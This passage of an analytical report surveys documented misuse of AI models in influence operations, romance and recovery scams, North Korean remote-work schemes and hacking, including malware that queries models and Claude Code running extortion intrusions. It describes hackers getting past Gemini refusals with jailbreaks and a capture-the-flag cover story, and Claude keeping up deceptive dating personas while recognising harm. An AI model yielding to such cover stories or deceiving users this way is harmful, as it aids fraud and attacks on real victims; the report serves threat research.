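Google also reported, in May 2026, that AI had not given influence operators "breakthrough capabilities". Operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using it for research, writing and translation, and to make political satire, some of it for printed posters. The most notable advance came from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, which added fake narration to real news videos, apparently by cloning the journalists' voices. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that there had still been no major advance by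 September, although operators had become more productive at translating and inventing personas.

### Where the audiences came from

"Fish Food" offers the best evidence of how much AI-written text contributes to reach. Its operators had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. One of them used a single prompt to produce seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since ChatGPT wrote both tweets in one batch, AI use can hardly explain the difference. This is only one batch, and the tweets weren't identical, but follower counts very likely mattered most.

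An operation with few followers can try to place its work in real publications. In the "No Bell" operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. African news websites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and his apparent photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, so the news sites were probably its best route to readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a Chinese operator placed anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

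Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who had used Claude to produce daily material for a local station called Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Claude wrote scripts and posts that supported Russia and attacked France. It also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote the criteria that the operators used to score the staff's articles. After the articles were scored, Claude recommended which staff to keep and which to dismiss. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources.

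Anthropic also found four people using Claude to write or edit material for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik and RT. At least one item aired, and a Telegram post that exactly matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. In general, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material. There is evidence that the radio station broadcast the propaganda, but not of how many people listened. The station already had a frequency and a daily schedule, so AI mostly saved its staff work.

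### More advanced than expected

Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI would attract firms that sell influence and make it affordable to argue with people individually. Both have happened, and some operators have gone further by letting AI make decisions that a person used to make.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) describes an early example. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had its own political persona, and Claude decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore each post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though this may mean only that they liked or answered those people's posts. Nothing went viral, but the operator was trying instead to promote moderate political views over a long period.

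By 2026, some operators had also stopped writing new instructions for each session with a model. Anthropic linked one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user had written a long file describing a campaign to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and Claude received the same file in hundreds of sessions. An Iranian exile network with ties to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an opposition movement, had an agent that several people could use. Its memory files contained banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection, so the agent could keep producing propaganda in the same style without anyone directing each session.

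The exile network also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. After reading about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, the agent copied his writing style and discussed politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people. The operators used the conversations to compile files on people inside Iran, where talking to the wrong person about politics can be dangerous. Of the operations described here, this one comes closest to Google DeepMind's manipulation level, which concerns people who interact with a model directly.

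Mitchell reported in September 2026 that Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding, because Google can't see prompts sent to Claude and outsiders can find little evidence of private Telegram chats. It is also unclear whether the impersonation succeeded, since Anthropic knows that the conversations took place but not whether they persuaded anyone.

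The operation linked to the Emirates tried to influence the United Nations. Its user impersonated a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The user made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates, which UN investigators had criticised for their conduct in Sudan. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered, but in its account of the case it says it couldn't confirm that the testimony had reached its intended audience.

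People helped run all of these operations. A committee approved the exile network's material, and the Kenyan user supplied the message before asking Claude for 50 tweets at a time. A Bangladeshi operation was more automated. One person with 29 Claude accounts used a program called fake_news_3.py to produce batches of 15 headlines and three invented stories, and another script scheduled videos for YouTube.

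Anthropic has also tested how much of this work a model could do alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of results for the earlier 2026 model Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps. It couldn't effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts by itself. The fully trained version refused both test scenarios from the start.

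### What low reach can and cannot prove

These figures don't show that AI propaganda is harmless, because view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, or even whether a person saw the post. Anthropic found an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, built by a Turkish company, with about a thousand fake accounts and a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive. Someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. The platform's records showed millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them.

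The Breakout Scale doesn't measure belief either. Its advantage, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, is that investigators can estimate impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. This makes the scale practical but limits what a low rating can prove. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One and concluded that they had failed to influence any real people. The rating supports the weaker claim that investigators saw no sign of the tweets spreading.

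SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) proposes a much stricter test, comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. This would be difficult for the data centre campaign. Many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, and the operators linked to genuine news stories about those prices, so researchers would need to know how opinion would have changed anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such comparison for the operations described here, so their cases can't establish whether AI propaganda changes minds.

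Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns meant to go viral, but not those that work through personal relationships or by joining a community. In 2025, Anthropic had asked for better measures of such campaigns. Testimony at the UN, for example, needs to convince only a few diplomats. If it led to a policy response, the operation would qualify for Category Six even if few people had heard the testimony, but an investigator would have to prove that the testimony led to the response.

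Harassment that aims to silence one person can also succeed even if few people see the posts. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By November 2025, X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. The user also reported that some dissidents had become less active or given up altogether.

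Enforcement also makes low reach harder to interpret. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience, and nobody knows how many people they would have reached. The most persuasive operation may also be undetected. Investigators often catch operators through their mistakes, such as publishing near-identical articles within minutes of each other, and a more careful operator would make fewer mistakes.

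However, the possibility of undetected operations can't settle whether AI propaganda works, because that possibility would remain even if such propaganda never worked. Some operations are also harder to hide than others. A campaign to persuade millions of people through posts and articles has to be visible to them, so journalists and platforms would probably notice it, even if they couldn't tell that AI had written the material. An operation in private chats could stay hidden for much longer.

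In more than two years of published cases, investigators have also found no breakout that they could attribute to AI-written text. The three Category Four operations reached that level through news websites and a radio station, and the most successful "Fish Food" tweet came from an account with hundreds of thousands of followers. AI let operators produce enough text in enough languages, but most of them lacked readers, and a better model doesn't bring them an audience. These cases are fairly good evidence against the fear that a flood of AI-written posts would sway whole populations. They are much weaker evidence about private conversations, in which a model can adapt to one person over weeks and there is no public view count to check.

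## Fraud, romance scams and fake employees

Romance scams take place in private conversations, as some influence operations do, but scammers often keep records of the results. When a scam centre pastes its financial records into ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators can see how much the scammers expect to get from each victim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ban fraud but set no capability threshold for it.

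### How scammers use AI at each stage

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. The zing is whatever excites or frightens the target, such as a romance, an easy profit or a legal threat. The sting is the demand for money.

The operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" in February 2026 used AI in all three stages. It very likely ran from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, and paid social media platforms to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship, then sent him to Telegram.

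On Telegram, scam workers using ChatGPT and an automated system split the work of chatting with the male targets. They directed the men to fake dating platforms that displayed AI-written announcements congratulating imaginary clients on winning prizes. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final payment the "kill". In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200.) Once a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him.

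The scammers also used ChatGPT to run the office. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and wrote daily reports that listed each victim with an estimated "kill" value. One user seeking tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

A second Cambodian operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. It invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money, and imitated the website of the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that takes reports of online fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar membership card and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from asking anyone else for help. The fake lawyers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, then asked for a 15 per cent service fee in advance. Most of the scammers' requests to ChatGPT,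 though, were for translation, or for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer.

Translation is the most common use in nearly all these cases. In June 2025 OpenAI described a scam called "Wrong Number", whose Chinese-speaking operators used ChatGPT to converse in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They offered people more than $5 to like a single social media post, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. They apparently didn't use ChatGPT for their opening messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, probably because they could send everyone the same script, but they needed it once the targets began to reply.

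OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that all the scam networks the company had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort and reach more people. Most added AI to their existing methods. Some more ambitious networks had ChatGPT write biographies for fake investment experts and then answer targets in character. Reaching the right people was still important. OpenAI thought targeted adverts were a key reason people responded to the "Date Bait" scam. Similarly, follower counts had mattered more than AI-written text in the influence operations.

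The network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, probably from the Poipet area of Cambodia. Its users made images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and mentioned detention and escape attempts in some conversations. Some of these users may therefore have been victims of forced labour.

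### How much the scammers took

OpenAI wrote that "Date Bait" was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. A target isn't necessarily a victim, since a man who chats with a fake receptionist may never pay. The Poipet network may also have had hundreds of targets. The scammers' messages in that case and in "False Witness" suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars.

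Some outside evidence suggests that people lost money. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about the "False Witness" scam, and some people recruited by "Wrong Number" demanded refunds. Even if "Date Bait" took $5,000 every day, it would make less than $2 million a year. That could ruin many of its victims, but it is far less than the losses the safety frameworks anticipate.

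### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea evades sanctions by placing workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how these workers used Claude to invent careers, tailor their CVs to particular vacancies, practise for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used Claude to do the job. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already being employed, and 61 per cent of their activity was front-end development, or work on the parts of a website or app that users see.

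According to Anthropic, North Korea used to train such workers for years at institutions like Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many it could send out. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit. The workers Anthropic found seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help. Its simulated examples of their prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and the meaning of an emoticon and the phrase "first picnic of the season".

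Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but chat records don't show what the workers could have done without AI. Many qualified programmers now let AI write most of their code. The workers' elementary questions about English and office software are stronger evidence. Anthropic relied on public reporting when it said the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. It also cited an FBI assessment that such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure is the total and doesn't show how much AI added.

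OpenAI had described similar schemes two months earlier, but was more cautious about who was behind them. It couldn't determine the users' nationalities or locations, and said only that their behaviour matched what others had attributed to North Korea. The users probably formed two groups, core operators and contractors. The core operators wrote scripts that produced CVs automatically, and drafted messages to recruit Americans who would receive company laptops, which the operators or contractors could then control from abroad. The contractors, some of whom seemed to be in Africa, filled in job applications and asked when they would be paid. OpenAI couldn't assess how many of them got jobs.

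The two accounts are fairly consistent. Anthropic saw mostly workers who already had jobs, while OpenAI saw more of the hiring process. But OpenAI's evidence complicates the idea that AI alone removed the limit on the number of workers, because hiring contractors in other countries also avoids the need to train workers at Kim Il Sung University. The scheme also still needs people in the United States to receive the laptops.

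If Anthropic is right, AI gave people with little training the abilities of specialists. Developers had feared this when they wrote their frameworks, but no framework covered the skill involved, which was building ordinary websites. The workers apparently did it well enough to satisfy their employers.

### Thousands of invented dates

In most romance scams, a person still has to read each message and send the reply. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that made this easier. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its makers marketed it to romance scammers. It offered several AI models, including Claude, which the makers advertised as having high emotional intelligence. A user could, for example, ask the bot to write a compliment and then send it to a potential victim. Other criminals had used Claude to build services that checked and resold stolen credit cards or supplied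 false identities.

By April 2026 a Chinese app studio had automated most of the conversation as well. Anthropic found that the studio, which it calls GTG-15001, had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

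About a quarter of the profiles did belong to real people, whom the studio hired to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do. This reassured users who had become suspicious. The workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. Users in the United States bought coins in the app to pay for messages and matches. The studio's software also invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

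No single conversation revealed the scheme; an investigator had to connect thousands of personas, the apps and the studio's accounts to see it. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-play app, in which people knowingly chat with an invented character. They barred Claude from disclosing that it was automated and required it to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The conversations were fraudulent because the user believed the other person was real and paid on that basis, and the evidence for that was in the adverts and the payment system. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

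Anthropic does not estimate how much the users spent, and some of the 25,000 may have paid nothing. It also says GTG-15001 used no new techniques for misusing a model. But the operation was more advanced than "Date Bait" in one important respect, because software carried on most of the relationships day to day and people mainly made it look real.

### The three-to-one estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers were using it to run them. For every scam operation it described that month, OpenAI had seen the model help someone correctly recognise the scam.

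The estimate's units are unclear. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter, says that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it, and that scam checks account for about 15 million messages a month. Dreazen (2025), in *Event Recap*, reports the ratio as one of interactions to attempts. If both sides of the ratio are messages, scammers were sending at least five million a month.

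The estimate is decent evidence that many people find ChatGPT useful for checking suspicious messages. It can't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables, because each check protects one potential victim, while a scammer can send one AI-written text to thousands of phones. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises, and some people who checked a message would have ignored it anyway.

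The people most at risk from scams may also be the least likely to check for them. In a poll of 1,034 American adults that OpenAI cites, older people worried more than average about scams, but only 16 per cent of them had used AI to spot one, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. Someone who enjoys talking to a GTG-15001 persona also has little reason to check whether it is a scam.

### Whether fraud belongs in a safety framework

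There are good reasons for safety frameworks to leave out most fraud. The methods are old, each theft is small by the frameworks' standards, and usage policies already let developers ban the scammers. A capability threshold would also work poorly against most of these cases, because the ability scammers use most is translation, which nobody wants to restrict.

The counterargument is that few individual losses would count as a disaster, but together they are far larger than most disasters. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to IC3 in 2025, in more than a million complaints, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). IC3 attributed $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $929 million to romance and confidence scams and $362.9 million to employment scams.

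It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that 22,364 of the complaints concerned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4 per cent of total losses. SecureWorld calls the figure a floor, which is probably right because victims often can't tell that AI was used. A victim of "False Witness" would have had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had translated the lawyer's messages, and recovery scams of this kind cost an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International. But many victims who did notice AI would have lost the money without it. Even if AI had caused all the losses reported to IC3, they would have to grow about tenfold to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

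So fraud fails OpenAI's test largely because of where OpenAI set the threshold. Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, published a framework in February of that year with four criteria that closely match four of the five OpenAI adopted two months later. Meta put no figure on catastrophic harm, and its list of catastrophic outcomes included widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. In its threat model, AI would automate a scam from start to finish, including grooming victims and moving money, for much less than criminals would pay on the black market.

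The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps fraud on the list but no longer requires AI to automate the whole scam. Automating some of the steps, such as choosing victims, writing messages or inventing personalities, is enough if it makes scams much larger and cheaper. Meta's examples of the relevant abilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money with little human help.

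Meta's approach seems better for cases like GTG-15001 because it excludes translation and focuses on automation, which could make fraud grow much faster than the number of people willing to commit it. Claude models already on general release could maintain thousands of false relationships at once. None of the scams described here relied on AI to launder the proceeds. "Date Bait" took bank transfers, "False Witness" asked for cryptocurrency, and GTG-15001 sent some of its users to outside payment companies.

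## Hackers using AI as an assistant

Hackers first used AI for much the same tasks as scammers did. In most of the hacking cases that OpenAI and Google published up to October 2025, people asked a model to research a target, translate a phishing email or debug a script. They worked faster, but investigators found little sign that AI let them do anything hackers couldn't already do.

### State-linked hackers on Gemini

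Google's January 2025 study found that Gemini's users included more than 20 groups backed by China, more than ten backed by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. The Iranian groups used it most, and APT42, a group known for phishing, accounted for over 30 per cent of their use. APT42 used Gemini to research defence experts and to put text into fluent English, but it spent most of its effort on software flaws that were already public.

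According to Google, the Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator. Many were about what to do after a break-in, such as how to install software across a network without anyone noticing. North Korean groups asked about nuclear power plants in South Korea and got answers anyone could have found with a search engine. They also drafted cover letters, probably to help place fake remote workers.

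The three Russian groups used Gemini very little, and mostly for harmless tasks. Google didn't know why, but suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms, where companies could monitor them, or running models on their own machines. In June 2025 Google found Russian government hackers using the Chinese model Qwen, so their low use of Gemini probably didn't reflect how much they used AI overall.

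Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It compared AI tools for skilled hackers to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security testers and criminals already used. Less skilled hackers could use AI to learn and to build tools sooner. Microsoft and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion the year before, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*.

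Gemini's refusals may explain part of this result. Some hackers pasted in jailbreaks copied from the internet, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. One of these hackers asked for a tool to knock websites offline and gave up when Gemini refused. The study therefore describes what hackers got from Gemini with its safeguards on and without trying very hard. It can't show what the model could have done without safeguards.

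By November 2025, some hackers had found more effective cover stories for their requests. Google described a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find flaws in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but it helped once the hacker claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people break into practice systems. The hacker began many later requests with the same claim.

### "Old playbooks"

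In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking hacker who hid malware in a fake version of a popular tool for video game players. The hacker opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, asked for one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. When the malware crashed, the hacker pasted the code and the error message into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. These conversations let OpenAI see both the malware and the servers that controlled it. OpenAI worked with the hosting site to remove the malware, and saw no sign that it had spread widely.

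The same report covers accounts linked to two Chinese state groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The users wanted help with scripts to guess passwords and scan servers, and looked for public information about American military networks. One user also researched how to have a model read the results of a scan, write the next command, and repeat. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given any of these users anything they couldn't have got from public sources. But the user researching automation had outlined the basic loop of an AI hacking agent five months before Anthropic exposed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which an agent carried out many stages of the attack.

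In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The three hacking cases in its report that month fit this description. A Russian-speaking developer of password-stealing tools couldn't get ChatGPT to write openly malicious code, so asked for innocent-looking pieces, probably to assemble elsewhere. The Korean-speaking users whom OpenAI declined to attribute gave each account its own narrow job, such as setting up a server or adapting a browser extension.

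In the third case, Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. They had ChatGPT adjust the tone and add local terms, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic, but then used a simple key that never changed. ChatGPT made their emails more fluent and their coding quicker. OpenAI judged the users competent but unsophisticated.

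### Speed or new abilities

The claim that hackers gained no new abilities is truer of hackers as a whole than of individual groups. In November 2025 Google described a group, probably Chinese, that used Gemini to attack cloud systems and other technology it didn't know well. Google counted this as a gain in productivity. But a group that can attack systems it couldn't handle before has gained an ability, even if other hackers already had it.

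An Iranian group called TEMP.Zagros is a similar case. It had relied on public hacking tools, but used Gemini for research while developing its own malware, which Google called an evolution in the group's capability. TEMP.Zagros also pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. Neither case proves that the hackers needed Gemini, since both groups might have learned the same things from manuals.

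Phishing probably benefited most. In February 2026 Google reported that APT42 had given Gemini a target's biography and used it to invent a persona or story that would get a reply. North Korean hackers who posed as recruiters looked up job roles and salaries at defence companies. Google also warned that bad grammar was no longer a reliable sign of phishing, and that hackers could use a model to chat with a target for some time before sending any malware. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this use of AI in 2018, but they expected criminals to do it in bulk, whereas these hackers pursued selected targets.

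Criminals who sold AI tools to other criminals advertised much the same uses. Almost every notable tool Google found for sale in 2025 offered help with phishing. The sellers of one, Xanthorox, claimed it was a custom-built model, but Google found it ran on commercial products, including Gemini.

Outside assessments were similar. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, found that AI had made attackers more efficient but not "smarter", according to Help Net Security's *Malicious actors' GenAI use has yet to match the hype*. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security firm CrowdStrike's estimate that attacks by hackers using AI rose 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Most of these attacks relied on existing methods, and the increase may partly reflect established hackers taking up AI rather than additional attacks.

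### Malware that queries a model

Google's November 2025 report also described a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which hackers had begun deploying malware that queries a model while it runs, as well as using AI to be more productive. Ordinary malware carries its own instructions, so security software can learn to recognise them. A program that gets some of its code from a model can run slightly different code each time, which makes it harder to recognise.

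The table lists the main examples from Google's reports of November 2025 and February and May 2026.

| Malware | What the model supplied | Whether hackers used it on victims |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code, meant to evade antivirus software | No; experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts to search for, steal and encrypt files | No; proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect documents and information about the computer | Yes, against Ukraine |
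| QUIETVAULT | Help searching an infected computer for passwords and other secrets | Yes |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run a second piece of malware | Probably not; proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Directions for tapping and swiping on an Android phone | Unclear; Google reported no specific victims |

PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because one version had Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. But PROMPTFLUX's developer had switched off the function that let it update itself, and Google found that the program couldn't yet break into a device or network.

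PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that queried Qwen, matters more because Russian government hackers used it in a real campaign, where they disguised it as an image generator. Qwen's contribution was still modest, since a competent Windows administrator could write the commands it supplied. The hackers could have put those commands in the program themselves, but presumably queried Qwen to make the malware harder to detect.

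HONESTCUE shows why developers find this kind of misuse hard to block. It sent Gemini prompts for short, ordinary programs, and Google said the prompts were unlikely to seem malicious out of context. Its maker was probably one person or a small group with modest technical skill.

PROMPTSPY left the most decisions to the model. It sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returned the next tap or swipe. The security firm ESET discovered the malware and reported that it used Gemini to keep itself running. Google found that the malware's operators could also give it other goals. Google could cut off its access to Gemini, so its makers let the operators replace its access keys remotely. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in the Google Play store.

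Google was right that hackers had started to use such malware in operations, but "new operational phase" overstates how much had changed. Its November report listed five programs, three of which hackers had used on victims. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, merely contained text meant to get past AI-based security tools. The other two, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, stole documents and passwords, as older malware had long done.

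Google was also more cautious in other statements. Google (2025) wrote in a summary the same day that hackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Its full report described several state groups' use of Gemini as similar to what it had found in January. Three months after that summary, Google still hadn't seen any state-backed group gain "breakthrough capabilities", and it called the newer programs early indicators of what hackers might do.

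### A study of 832 banned accounts

Most misuse reports describe only a handful of cases each, but in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

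They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the score is a sum, someone who built dangerous malware can score fairly high even if there is no known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

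About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84 per cent used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. So most users had Claude help them prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions once they were inside.

Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users as clearly. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match), and the correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. People who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were no riskier than those who used the ordinary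 chatbot.

The scoring method partly explains the result for lateral movement. It counts the model's contribution and the impact, and someone who uses Claude inside a victim's network will probably score high on both. Guru and colleagues also found more low- and mid-skill users turning to Claude for live operations in the second half of the year. This finding is more informative because it bears on the developers' fears about less capable attackers.

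The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher also rose, from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute much of this rise to a shift from preparation to live operations, but the shift they measured was fairly small. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent. The most common techniques barely changed over the year. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise, so the higher scores are only moderate evidence that hackers had become more dangerous.

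The study can't show how common any of these uses were among hackers generally, because Anthropic included only banned accounts it had enough detail to classify. Someone who only had Claude translate a phishing email would leave little to classify, so the sample probably contains too many people who built tools. This could explain why malware development was the most common use in Anthropic's sample, while Google reported in May 2026 that hackers mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting.

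The number of accounts can also overstate the number of hackers. The Russian-speaking hacker in OpenAI's June 2025 report opened a new account for every conversation, and anyone doing the same with Claude could appear in the sample many times. The number of hackers using AI is very likely growing, as Guru and colleagues write, but a selected group of banned accounts isn't enough to establish that.

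### Below the thresholds

Most of this activity would have counted as Medium under OpenAI's first framework, but it falls below the High threshold in the April 2025 version. None of the hackers in OpenAI's June and October reports had ChatGPT run a whole attack on a well-defended target, and OpenAI didn't find any who had automated the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind's lower threshold, for opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, also required a model to automate the entire attack.

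But thresholds are defined by what a model can do, and hackers weren't making full use of the models they had. OpenAI's models were also improving quickly, with their success rate in capture-the-flag tests rising from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. SC Media reported that in December, two months after the "old playbooks" report, OpenAI said it would treat all its future models as though they could reach High. The finding that hackers had used AI only as an assistant was therefore weak evidence about what they might do with the next model.

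People remained in charge of most attacks for some time after that. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* reported that a human was still typically involved in running them. Even in November 2026, when Google was warning of autonomous attacks, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers still mostly went after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale" (quoted in Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

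However, a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold by removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, even if it uses no new methods. A hacker who still has to read each answer and type each command is one of those bottlenecks, so a model could cross the threshold by carrying out existing methods without a person at each step.

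## The 2025 campaigns in which AI did most of the hacking

Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 came close to removing that bottleneck. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude to break into organisations and extort money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, which it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Both relied on Claude Code, which can run commands on a computer as well as write them.

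In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how hackers' use of AI changed during 2025. In March, hackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, the group GTG-1002 had Claude carry out its intrusions.

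### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic called the criminal GTG-2002 and estimated that the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal chose them opportunistically. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff log in to a network from outside, and sorted the possible entry points by country and technology.

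Once the criminal had access to a network, Claude Code looked for important servers, collected passwords and gave advice on reaching other systems. It also altered hacking tools to make them harder for antivirus software to recognise. It then extracted and organised the stolen data, which included bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents.

GTG-2002 threatened to publish its victims' stolen data instead of encrypting their files, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude Code analyzed the stolen financial records to set the ransom amounts, and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's own figures and the regulations for its industry. The notes appeared when the victim's computers started up and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Claude Code also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make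 money from the data, such as selling it to other criminals or blackmailing the people it concerned.

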